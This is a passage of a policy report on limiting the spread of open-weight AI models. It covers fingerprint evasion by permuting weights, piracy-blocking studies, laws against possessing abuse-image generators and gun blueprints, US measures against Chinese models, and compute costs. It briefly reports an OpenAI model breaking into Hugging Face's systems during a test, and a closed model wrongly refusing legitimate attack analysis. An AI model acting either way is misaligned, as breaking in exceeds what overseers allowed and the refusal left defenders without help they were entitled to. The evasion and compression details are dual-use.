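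A determined uploader can defeat the similarity test too. The order of the units in many layers doesn't matter, so a program can shuffle them, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, without changing the model's answers. The simple comparison above would then find little similarity, though a more careful program could work out the shuffle and undo it. Encryption is a better defence, since a host that sees only an encrypted file can't compare its contents. Hosts also can't check files that people exchange privately.

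Matching is therefore most useful against the casual re-uploading that followed each of Microsoft's withdrawals. Alpindale and M-vdBerg used the models' real names and explained what the files were, so a host that wanted to remove them would have had little need for fingerprints. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search by name would have missed it.

### What studies of film piracy found

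Economists have measured how takedowns change the use of pirated films, which, like published AI models, are files that anyone can copy. There seems to be no comparable study of AI models. The most useful evidence on piracy comes from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 major piracy sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014.

Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied the first two rounds in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015) and the third in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016). They used records of the websites that a panel of British internet users visited before and after each block. People's viewing habits change for many reasons, so they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. If the heavy users' behaviour changed more, the block was probably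 the cause, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

Danaher and Smith had earlier used a similar method in *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014) to study Megaupload, a large file host that US authorities shut down in January 2012. They compared two film studios' digital sales and rentals across 12 countries, some of which had used Megaupload much more than others.

| Event | Sites affected | Measured effect |
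|---|---|---|
| UK block, 2012 | The Pirate Bay | Little change in legal viewing; users moved to other pirate sites or VPNs |
| UK block, 2013 | 19 sites | Use of paid streaming sites rose 12% among users of the blocked sites |
| UK block, 2014 | 53 sites | Piracy fell 22% among users of the blocked sites; visits to paid streaming sites rose 6% |
| US shutdown, 2012 | Megaupload | The two studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5 to 8.5% |

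In the 2014 round, visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90 per cent, and the affected users did not visit other pirate sites more often. Yet their total piracy fell by only 22 per cent, which implies that the blocked sites had accounted for only about a quarter of it. Many people kept using unblocked pirate sites they already knew.

Blocking one site, even the most famous, had little effect, but blocking many at once had a moderate one. After a single block, people only need to find one replacement, but they may give up when several familiar sites disappear together.

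There is also evidence that the benefits can fade. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert studied the shutdown of kino.to, a popular German streaming site, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018). Piracy fell at first but soon recovered as users moved to other sites, and few switched to legal services. The pirate market ended up more fragmented, which would make the next shutdown harder. The British results may partly reflect better legal alternatives, since Netflix launched in Britain in 2012 but not in Germany until 2014. The American film industry's trade association also gave money to the research centre where Smith and Telang worked. That doesn't make their results wrong, but it is a reason to give the German study some weight.

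### How far the piracy results carry over

The British experience with blocking piracy sites suggests that model hosts should act together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 left Hugging Face while Civitai kept it, and the models that Civitai banned moved to Hugging Face. These cases resemble the block on The Pirate Bay, after which its users moved to other sites. If the main hosts all removed a model on the same day and rejected new uploads, the effect might be closer to that of the later British blocks, but nobody has tested this.

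People may give up looking for a withdrawn model more easily than for a particular film, because models are easier to replace. Someone who wants to make birthday cards, for example, can use any of hundreds of image generators. Most people would probably not search for a withdrawn model when they could easily get a similar one. A person who wants a model because it lacks safeguards has fewer acceptable substitutes and more reason to keep looking.

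Blocking also works better against people who have to keep coming back. A film pirate wants something new every week, so a blocked site is a repeated nuisance. Someone who wants a model needs to download it only once, and blocking the website after that doesn't affect them. Similarly, a takedown in the second week doesn't remove the copies people downloaded in the first.

The value of a takedown depends mostly on how many people it has to stop. A film studio can count a 22 per cent fall in piracy as a success, because each person who stops pirating may become a customer. If 10,000 people would each use a model to harass a classmate, the same fall would spare about 2,200 victims. But if 30 groups wanted a model's help to build a weapon, and takedowns left each with only a 10 per cent chance of getting a copy, the probability that at least one would get it is 96 per cent, assuming the chances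 were independent. With five groups it would be 41 per cent, which is better than near certainty but still more than any government would want to rely on. The groups' chances would probably be higher than 10 per cent, because people with the skill to build a weapon can also use a VPN and BitTorrent.

Takedowns can also reach casual users through the websites they visit, since many never handle the weights themselves. IEEE Spectrum describes dozens of "undressing" websites, many based on open-weight image models, where a visitor uploads a photograph of a clothed person and gets back a fake nude. People find these sites through ordinary searches and pay by credit card. San Francisco's city attorney sued in August 2024 to shut down a group of them. Search engines can stop listing such sites, internet providers can block them, and card companies can refuse their payments, even if the underlying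 model has been widely copied. Many visitors, like casual film pirates, would probably give up, but an operator needs only one copy of the weights to open another site under a new name.

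## Laws against possessing files that can be copied

Some legislatures have gone further than takedowns and made it a crime to possess certain files. So far these laws cover purpose-built tools, such as designs for printable guns and image models adapted to depict child abuse. American politicians have proposed restrictions on general-purpose Chinese models that many companies already use, but hardly any of these proposals have become law.

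Britain has punished the possession of indecent photographs of children since 1988, and most such photographs are now digital. Police can't delete every copy, but removing one does some good even if thousands survive, because each new viewer wrongs the child again. An image model is harder to deal with, because anyone with a single copy can keep producing new pictures.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

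Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of ...". It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone who gets at least a year goes on the sex offenders register. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

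A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are information in electronic form. A website that makes images for its visitors is a service, so its operator could be guilty even if someone else stores the weights. The word "facilitating" probably also covers small add-on files, which contain only changes to an existing image model and do nothing without it.

Parliament has passed the offence, but on 25 August 2026 the official text of the Act still marked section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Police could not charge anyone with the offence at that point.

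A government factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains why the government wanted the offence. Offenders were fine-tuning ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some were selling the resulting models. The abuse images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models were not, so an offender could keep a model, delete each picture after looking at it, and leave the police with little to find.

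The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images online, found a web page with links to models that depicted 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The government puts the rise at 26,385 per cent, which implies 13 videos the year before, though some of the increase may come from more thorough searching. A model trained to depict one child is much like a photograph of her because everyone who has it can harm the same person, so taking it away from any one of them helps her a little.

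### Why general models fall outside the offence

The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the thing for. A law against anything *capable* of producing abuse images could have made criminals of everyone in Britain who had a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, although nearly all of them presumably wanted it for something else. In its factsheet, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the targets as people who optimise models for abuse.

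Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Runway published it is probably not a generator under the Act, because Runway made it to produce pictures of all kinds, even though its training data included links to abuse images. If someone fine-tunes it on abuse images to make more of them, the new version is a generator. Someone who uses the unaltered model to make illegal pictures commits a crime by making them, but not by having the model.

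A purpose test will be harder to apply in some cases. Many people adapt image models to make adult pornography, and some of these versions can probably depict children too. To convict a person for having one, a prosecutor would need evidence of its purpose, such as its name, its training images, or a seller's description. But a purpose test handles altered copies better than fingerprint matching does, because a model adapted to make abuse images still meets the test after someone compresses or splits it.

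### Defences, hosts and searches

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person has a defence if he proves that he received a banned generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Believing that such generators are legal is no defence if he knows what the generator does.

The law also provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can authorise other organisations to hold generators for testing. Without that power, a researcher trying to make new models safer might have to break the law to find out what these ones can do.

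Internet providers that merely carry the data are exempt. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know an upload was a generator and promptly removes it or blocks access after finding out. Once the section is in force, a host that learns of such a model and keeps it online could be committing a crime, and so could a director who agreed to that. Hosts would have a much stronger reason to act on a report than they had when Microsoft withdrew its models. The offence extends to acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but a foreign host with no business in Britain would face little risk from it.

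Police still have to find the models. The same Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse material. A scan then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with a national database of known images. In a trial on 44 devices whose owners had consented, 70 per cent produced useful intelligence, and about a third of that was relevant to child protection. The scan recognises only images already in the database, so it would miss a model whose owner had deleted his pictures. But if he refuses to unlock the device, officers can arrest him, seize the device and copy everything on it, and might then find the model.

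### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Union targets the supply and use of similar tools. Lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes of real people, to the list of prohibited practices in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

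The prohibitions on that list apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it, but not to possessing it. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from these prohibitions. It generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who keeps an undressing model on his laptop therefore doesn't break the AI Act, although he may break a national criminal law by making or sharing the pictures.

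A company that breaks one of the prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine should work well against an app with a known owner and paying customers, but less well against an anonymous operator outside Europe. The British offence would let police arrest that operator if he came within reach, and would also cover someone who had never sold anything.

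### Gun blueprints in Australia

Australian states have banned the files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine needs to make a gun. Like model weights, these files are easy to copy and do no harm until somebody runs them on a machine.

In New South Wales, possessing a digital blueprint for a gun carries a maximum of 14 years in prison, according to *3D Printed Guns in NSW*, a guide by the criminal defence firm O'Brien Solicitors. The maximum for possessing an illegal pistol is the same, but the maximum for making an ordinary firearm without a licence is only ten years. Having the plans for a rifle can therefore carry a higher maximum sentence than building the rifle. Actual sentences are usually well below the maximum.

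Tasmania's offence dates from 1 July 2024 and covers only files that a machine can use, according to Tasmania Police's *Digital blueprints of firearms and firearm parts* (2024). A photograph of a diagram in a book stays legal until somebody converts it into a file that a printer can use. The police compare the offence to controls on precursor chemicals, the ingredients of illegal drugs, and argue that they need it because they can't always catch people in the act of making a gun.

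The comparison with chemicals explains why police want to step in early, but files are easier to replace. A gun maker can download a lost blueprint again the same day, while a drug maker who loses a drum of chemicals has to buy more from a seller who may report him.

South Australia's law took effect on 19 February 2026. According to South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*, a person can possess a file that is on someone else's computer, or on remote storage anywhere in the world that the person can access. The courts that convicted everyone in a car of possessing one pistol had stretched the idea of possession. Shared possession is more natural with files, because two people who share the password to an online folder can both use the blueprint in it at the same time.

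Licensed gun owners in South Australia may keep blueprints for guns they lawfully own, and researchers can apply for permits. A permit holder must guard the files against theft, report a security breach within 24 hours, and remove the files from any disk before disposing of it. The state is trying to stop lawful copies from turning into unlawful ones, and AI developers have the same problem with their weights.

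New South Wales has no separate offence of supplying a blueprint, although O'Brien Solicitors warns that a sender may be liable for what the recipient does, or under federal law. This seems a mistake for something that people can copy, because someone who sends a file to a thousand strangers spreads it far more than someone who downloads it once, yet both face the same blueprint charge. The British offence covers supplying and offering to supply, but the maximum sentence is five years, the same as for possession.

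### Prosecutions and availability

There is little good evidence on how prosecutors use these laws. O'Brien Solicitors describes three cases but names no defendant or court. A Gold Coast man got four years in 2021, with all but the first 12 months suspended, after police seized a printer, partly printed components and blueprints. A Sydney man got six years in 2023 for making several pistols and possessing ammunition. A Melbourne man supposedly got two years in 2022, wholly suspended, for possessing blueprints and making components. By then, Victoria had abolished suspended sentences for new offences under state law, so that account may be wrong.

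If the accounts are broadly right, all three men had also been making guns or parts, and none went to prison only for having a file. The firm says charges for having blueprints commonly come with other charges like these. Many investigations begin with a tip from a relative, a former partner or a housemate, and others with an online post or a suspicious purchase, such as ammunition bought by someone without a gun licence. Police then find the blueprints when they search the computer.

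Nobody seems to have measured whether these bans made blueprints harder to get. In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published the first famous one, for a printable plastic pistol called the Liberator. The US State Department got the group to take the files down within days, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. An Australian law can punish someone in Adelaide for downloading such a file but can't remove it from a server in another country.

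### What is left of the four jobs

Copying weakens early arrest the least of a possession ban's four purposes. If a housemate reports that a man has a 3D printer and a folder of gun designs, the police can arrest him before he builds anything. They can do the same with someone who has a model that depicts a neighbour's child. Other copies matter little in these cases because the police are worried about the particular person rather than the file in general.

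Possession of a banned file is still fairly easy to prove, though harder than possession of a pistol. Investigators can often show when someone downloaded a file and whether he opened it, and in both Britain and New South Wales the accused has to prove his ignorance. But prosecutors may have no case if the disk is encrypted, and they also have to prove that the file is what the law prohibits. A defence lawyer in New South Wales can argue that a design would never produce a working gun, and one in England will be able to argue about what a model was for.

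Deterrence depends on who is thinking of breaking the law. Suppose that 10,000 people have a banned file, that police catch 20 of them a year, and that each gets two years in prison. The average holder then risks about a day and a half in prison for each year he keeps the file. Doubling the sentence would raise this to only three days. An anonymous downloader may well ignore such a risk, but a company with a name and an address won't, and neither will a seller who has to advertise. By deterring hosts and sellers, the laws can slow copying even if they have little effect on people who already have the file.

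Possession bans now do almost nothing to limit supply, because seizing copies of a file doesn't make it any scarcer for the next person who wants it. The main exception is a file that few people have, such as an AI model of one particular child that an offender made for himself.

### American proposals against Chinese models

A purpose test does not work against a general model such as Kimi K3, which nobody made for crime and which most people run for ordinary reasons. American proposals therefore single out models by country of origin.

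Senator Josh Hawley, who had earlier questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025. It followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's launch of a cheap and capable model, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban imports of Chinese AI technology from 180 days after it became law. It defines this technology as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and the definition mentions hard drives. Anyone who wilfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties in export control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

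Even this bill would ban importing a model but not possessing one. An American could use the 180 days to download any model he wanted, which is long enough to download K3 more than 1,200 times in a row at one gigabit per second. For later models, only one person would have to import a copy illegally. Other Americans could then share it without importing anything, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. As of July 2026, the bill had not moved past the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 321 (119th) Bill Overview*.

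The Trump administration had also considered restrictions in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans, all of which officials blocked because they worried about stifling innovation. The launch of K3 in July 2026 revived the discussion, and in October Zhou (2026) reviewed its results in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering another measure, requiring US firms to disclose their use of Chinese AI (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

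| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting | Put Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List | Dropped in 2025; no listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| Host liability order | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025; discussed again in 2026 |
| Supply-chain rule | Use powers over foreign technology against Chinese open-weight models | Drafted and dropped in 2025; discussed again in 2026 |
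| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies from buying or using the models, or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Stop the Pentagon from buying or using the models and their derivatives | Not law by mid-October 2026 |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |

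The fourth plan from 2025 was for the government to warn about Chinese AI companies. The security agencies published an advisory in September 2026, but it was about distillation and banned nothing. Some government departments have banned their staff from using DeepSeek and other Chinese models, but companies can still use them, according to a July CNBC story that Slashdot quotes. The November rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect. It makes new models harder to train but doesn't restrict existing weights.

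The White House agreed on a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the framework expressly avoids restricting open models after release. So by late 2026 Americans could still lawfully download, keep and run K3.

### Blacklists and hosts

Z.AI, which American officials usually call Zhipu, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The list restricts what American companies may export to a business, but does little to restrict what they may download from it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that two major American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built Zhipu's models into their products. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also from Just Security, calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against imports. Listing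 Moonshot might deter some cautious companies, but if Zhipu is any guide, many would keep using its models.

The plan to make hosts liable would probably do more. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft can't guarantee the security of a model with trillions of weights that somebody else trained. Microsoft warns customers in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese ones, and leaves customers to assess the risks. If Microsoft were liable for every breach, it would probably stop offering these models. A few such decisions could remove Chinese models from most of the places where American businesses rent them, without any law against possession. Companies with their own computers could still run the weights themselves.

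*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. The department used those powers in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, arguing that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it used them against a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars.

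Kaspersky's software was also a file that anyone could copy, but the ban still worked reasonably well because the government stopped the company from sending updates to American customers, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. Weights don't need updates, so a copy of K3 will run as well in five years as it does today, although better models will have made it less attractive.

### Tracing a model's descendants

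Government purchasing rules can cover a model wherever it runs, but officials have to know which products contain it. Zhou explains that the Senate's defence bill defines a derivative as a model "substantially derived" from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi to build Composer 2, whose name doesn't mention Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Cursor's maker was about to be bought by SpaceX, a large Pentagon contractor, so what counts as a derivative could matter a great deal to both companies.

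An inspector who compared the weights would often recognise a fine-tuned or compressed version, but not a distilled one. The Pentagon would have to rely on the developer's records and honesty to detect distillation. The bill might still work, because a contractor that lied would risk losing its contracts and being prosecuted for fraud.

On 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on their seven-month investigation of companies that use Chinese models. The chairs compare the models to the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment that spread through American networks and that Congress later spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". But they accept that a model is harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

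*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists 12 non-binding recommendations, none of which would ban possession. They include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, an American programme to build competing open-weight models, and an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models inside a product. Together with a disclosure rule, the bill of materials would give the government something like Australia's gun register, but only for companies that filled it in truthfully.

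### Who would obey a ban

The usual objection to banning Chinese models is that nobody could enforce a ban. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports restricting some uses, but warns that "a rush to ban the models is bound to fail", since a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Four days after K3's launch, the technology journalist Uko (2026) raised the same problem in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

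The counterargument is that most American users of these models are legitimate businesses that mostly follow the rules. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. When the House committees asked about this, the company stressed that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. One of Axios' sources expected procurement rules and public pressure to have a "slower and more durable" effect without a formal ban. After K3 came out, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions, which suggests they did not plan to ignore them.

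Both sides can be right, because they are worried about different dangers. Senator Tom Cotton, who wants to bar government contractors from using Chinese models, fears that the weights contain hidden backdoors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. There is also some evidence of unintended flaws. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. These dangers fall on the companies that use the models and on their customers. If 95 per cent of companies stopped using the models, most of the danger would go, even if the files stayed on the internet.

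A ban that companies obey does much less to stop people who use a model to attack others. The House chairs describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Someone already committing a crime this serious won't delete his copy of the weights because the Commerce Department has told Amazon to stop hosting them.

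Such a ban could leave victims of cyberattacks worse off. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in 2026, Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the work with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. The China FIREWALL Act would exempt security research within the government, and a ban on companies would need a similar exemption.

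## What stays scarce after the weights are public

To analyse the attack on its systems, Hugging Face needed both a copy of GLM-5.2 and machines that could run it. Anyone can copy the weights, but using them takes computing time, which is rival in the same way as bread and pistols, because while one customer is renting a chip, nobody else can rent it. Attackers face this limit too, and how much it holds them back depends on the size of the model and how much work they want from it.

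### The memory K3 needs

Leading models run on accelerators, specialised chips with very fast memory attached. An accelerator reads weights from this memory for every token it produces. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them requires at least 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, or 12 with 141 gigabytes each, such as the H200. Either setup leaves little room for the working memory that stores information about the conversation.

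K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them per token. The next token may need a different 16, so all the experts have to stay in memory (AMD, 2026). The weights take up two-thirds of the memory on eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, takes up another 5 per cent.

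In practice, K3 needs more chips than this arithmetic suggests. The usual way to spread a model over several chips gives each one an equal slice of every layer. K3's layers divide evenly among 16 or 32 chips but not among 20, and with 16, each H100 would need to hold 98 gigabytes, which is more than it can. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, therefore uses 32. For H200s, a published recipe for running K3 uses two servers, which normally have 16 chips between them.

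Newer chips have more memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300s can hold K3, but eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short, according to Spheron (2026), another rental company. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists a minimum of 16 B200s.

Someone who lacks the accelerators to hold K3 in fast memory can still run it very slowly by reading the experts from a disk. By AMD's figures, the experts fill 1,446 of the file's 1,561 gigabytes. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, or about 26 gigabytes. A drive that reads one gigabyte a second, like the $300 SanDisk one, would need 26 seconds for each token and about 14 hours for an answer of 2,000 tokens. At seven gigabytes a second, which some drives in home computers can reach, the answer would take about two hours. Both estimates assume that the computer can keep the other 115 gigabytes in ordinary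 memory.

### What a cluster costs to rent

Most people who want to run K3 at a useful speed would rent the chips. In July 2026, Hyperstack paid its own lowest rate, a "spot" price of $2 per H100 per hour, or $64 an hour for all 32. Spot prices are lower because the provider can take the machines back at any time. Getting K3 ready took 52 minutes and cost about $55, mostly for chips that sat idle while the weights downloaded.

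Rents were higher in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimates the newer chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November. Multiplying an hourly price by the number of chips K3 needs gives the hourly cost of renting a cluster.

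| Cluster that can run K3 | Type of price | Cost per hour | Hours for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | Spot, 12 November (Spheron) | $53.92 | 18.5 |
| 32 H100s | Spot, 12 November (Spheron) | $70.40 | 14.2 |
| 8 B300s | Market estimate, 28 November (EconoTimes) | $86.80 | 11.5 |
| 32 H100s | Transactions, mid-October (EconoTimes) | $87.68 | 11.4 |
| 32 H100s | Advertised, mid-October (EconoTimes) | $112.96 | 8.9 |
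| 16 B200s | Market estimate, 28 November (EconoTimes) | $152.32 | 6.6 |

The $132 hard drive that can store K3 costs about as much as running the model on these clusters for one to two and a half hours. The drive is a one-time purchase, but the rent continues at the same hourly rate for as long as the model runs.

### One answer or thousands of agents

Hyperstack's cluster produced 5.8 tokens a second for a single user, so a 2,000-token answer would take nearly six minutes and cost about $6, on top of the $55 for setup. On eight of Nvidia's faster GB300 chips, vLLM measured 111 tokens a second. The same answer would take 18 seconds and cost about 43 cents at the late November rent for B300s. Anyone with $100 to spend can therefore ask K3 a question, and probably dozens more, without any company seeing them.

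The cost per token falls when many people use the cluster at once, because a chip can apply each weight it reads from memory to several users' tokens. When Hyperstack sent four requests together, its total speed rose from 5.8 to 14 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) measured a much faster, well-tuned service, which processed 6,083 tokens a second on each B300 during automated coding while every user still received 50 a second. That total includes the tokens K3 reads, which far outnumber the ones it writes when it works as a coding agent.

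SemiAnalysis puts the cost at 10 cents per million tokens, which implies a price of about $2.20 per chip per hour. At the late November rent of $10.85, a million tokens would cost about 50 cents. At that rate, running 10,000 agents that each handle 10 million tokens a day would take about 190 B300s and cost roughly $50,000 a day. A large company or a government can afford that, but most criminals can't keep paying it for long unless the agents earn money.

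Hacking often needs less than this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to produce working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. An attacker who wants a way into one organisation can easily afford that. Breaking into thousands of separately built systems would cost far more, although a single flaw in a popular browser can expose millions of people at once.

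### How the hardware needs shrink

Compression reduces the memory K3 needs. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, has cut Moonshot AI's file from 1.56 terabytes to 861 gigabytes, or to 594 gigabytes in its smallest version. In Unsloth's tests, the larger version's most likely next token matched the full model's 90 per cent of the time, and the smaller version's matched 79 per cent of the time. Many mismatches may be harmless, such as synonyms, but an error early in a long calculation can make the rest wrong.

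The smaller version needs about 610 gigabytes of memory, so it should fit on one server with eight H100s. At October's transaction price, that server would cost about $22 an hour, compared with $88 for 32 chips. Compressing a model well takes skill, though. Unsloth tested another group's version that was slightly larger than Unsloth's smallest and found that it predicted text far worse.

A user who needs only some of K3's abilities can cut more. *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF* is Unsloth's smallest version with 256 of the 896 experts in each layer deleted, chosen because K3 hardly uses them for English and programming. It takes up 441 gigabytes and runs on one Mac Studio desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Its maker says that it can still solve real programming tasks but lost much of its Chinese and Japanese by design. Nobody seems to have measured how much programming ability it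 lost, but an attacker who only wants help with code might accept the damage.

Privately owned computers can also share the work. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a test from December 2025 in which four linked Macs ran Kimi K2 Thinking, K3's smaller predecessor, at about 28 tokens a second. That is nearly five times K3's speed on Hyperstack's 32 H100s, which were connected by slow network links.

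Better software gets more output from the same chips. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, vLLM released a small companion model that drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass. This raised the speed for one user on 16 GB300s from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

A user needs fewer of the newer chips, but they haven't made renting cheaper. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and only the oldest chips became cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent increase in H100 rents and attributed it to demand for Claude and for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. A shortage like this makes both misuse and lawful use more expensive. But an increase from $1,000 to $1,400 would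 hardly deter an attacker who expects to make a fortune from a break-in.

### How soon a gaming computer catches up

Developers also build smaller models that match last year's large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long this takes, using the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then cost under $2,500.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit in each graphics card's memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 gibibytes. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and 2 for the software. The rest can hold about 40 billion weights if they are compressed to about four bits each, or 0.54 bytes on average. For the older RTX 4090, the limit was about 28 billion.

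It then collected scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, an index that combines several tests, and a ranking based on users' preferences. For each measure, it fitted one straight line to the best scores of the small open models over time and another to the best scores of any model. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag of models on a gaming card |
|---|---|
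| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, a science test | 7.4 months |
| LMArena, users' preferences | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. The figures also assume fairly short conversations. Models that reason step by step can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which takes about 15 gibibytes of working memory. By the same method, the card would then have room for only about 25 billion weights.

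This still seems to be the latest measurement for home computers, and nobody has shown that the lag stayed the same in 2026. Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that these models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. In October it put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Models that fit on a gaming card are a subset of open-weight models, so they must trail by at least as long. They may well trail by more, because K3 needs nearly 50 times the memory of an RTX 5090.

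Even so, Epoch AI expects any ability that exists today to become very cheap soon if these trends continue. A government that relies on scarce accelerators to contain a dangerous ability may therefore have only a year or two before people can run a model with that ability at home.

### What cloud providers can see and refuse

Until then, most people who want to run the largest models have to use a cloud company. If the company runs K3 itself and sells the answers, every prompt passes through its software, so the company can screen prompts, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Fable 5. However, some hosts promise not to keep prompts, and customers can choose the host that checks least.

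Someone who rents machines and loads the weights onto them reveals much less. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers already have useful information about such customers, including who pays, which chips they use and for how long. A provider can use this information to estimate how much computation a customer is using without reading the customer's data.

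In Hyperstack's test, one account rented four servers on the same private network and downloaded 6.24 terabytes in about half an hour, because each server needed its own copy of K3. Few customers do this, so a provider could easily pick out one who did. But it wouldn't know what the customer wanted the model for, since a bank that keeps its data private would do the same. Once the model is running, requests for malware and for a birthday poem look much the same from outside the machine. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look inside, which its contracts may forbid and some chips can prevent by encrypting their memory.

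A suspicious provider can quickly ask for identity documents, refuse the customer or switch off the machines. The customer then can't use the weights until he finds other machines. But he has many places to look, since Sarı's index alone covers 75 providers. False identities can also help him get access. Anthropic found that resellers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude.

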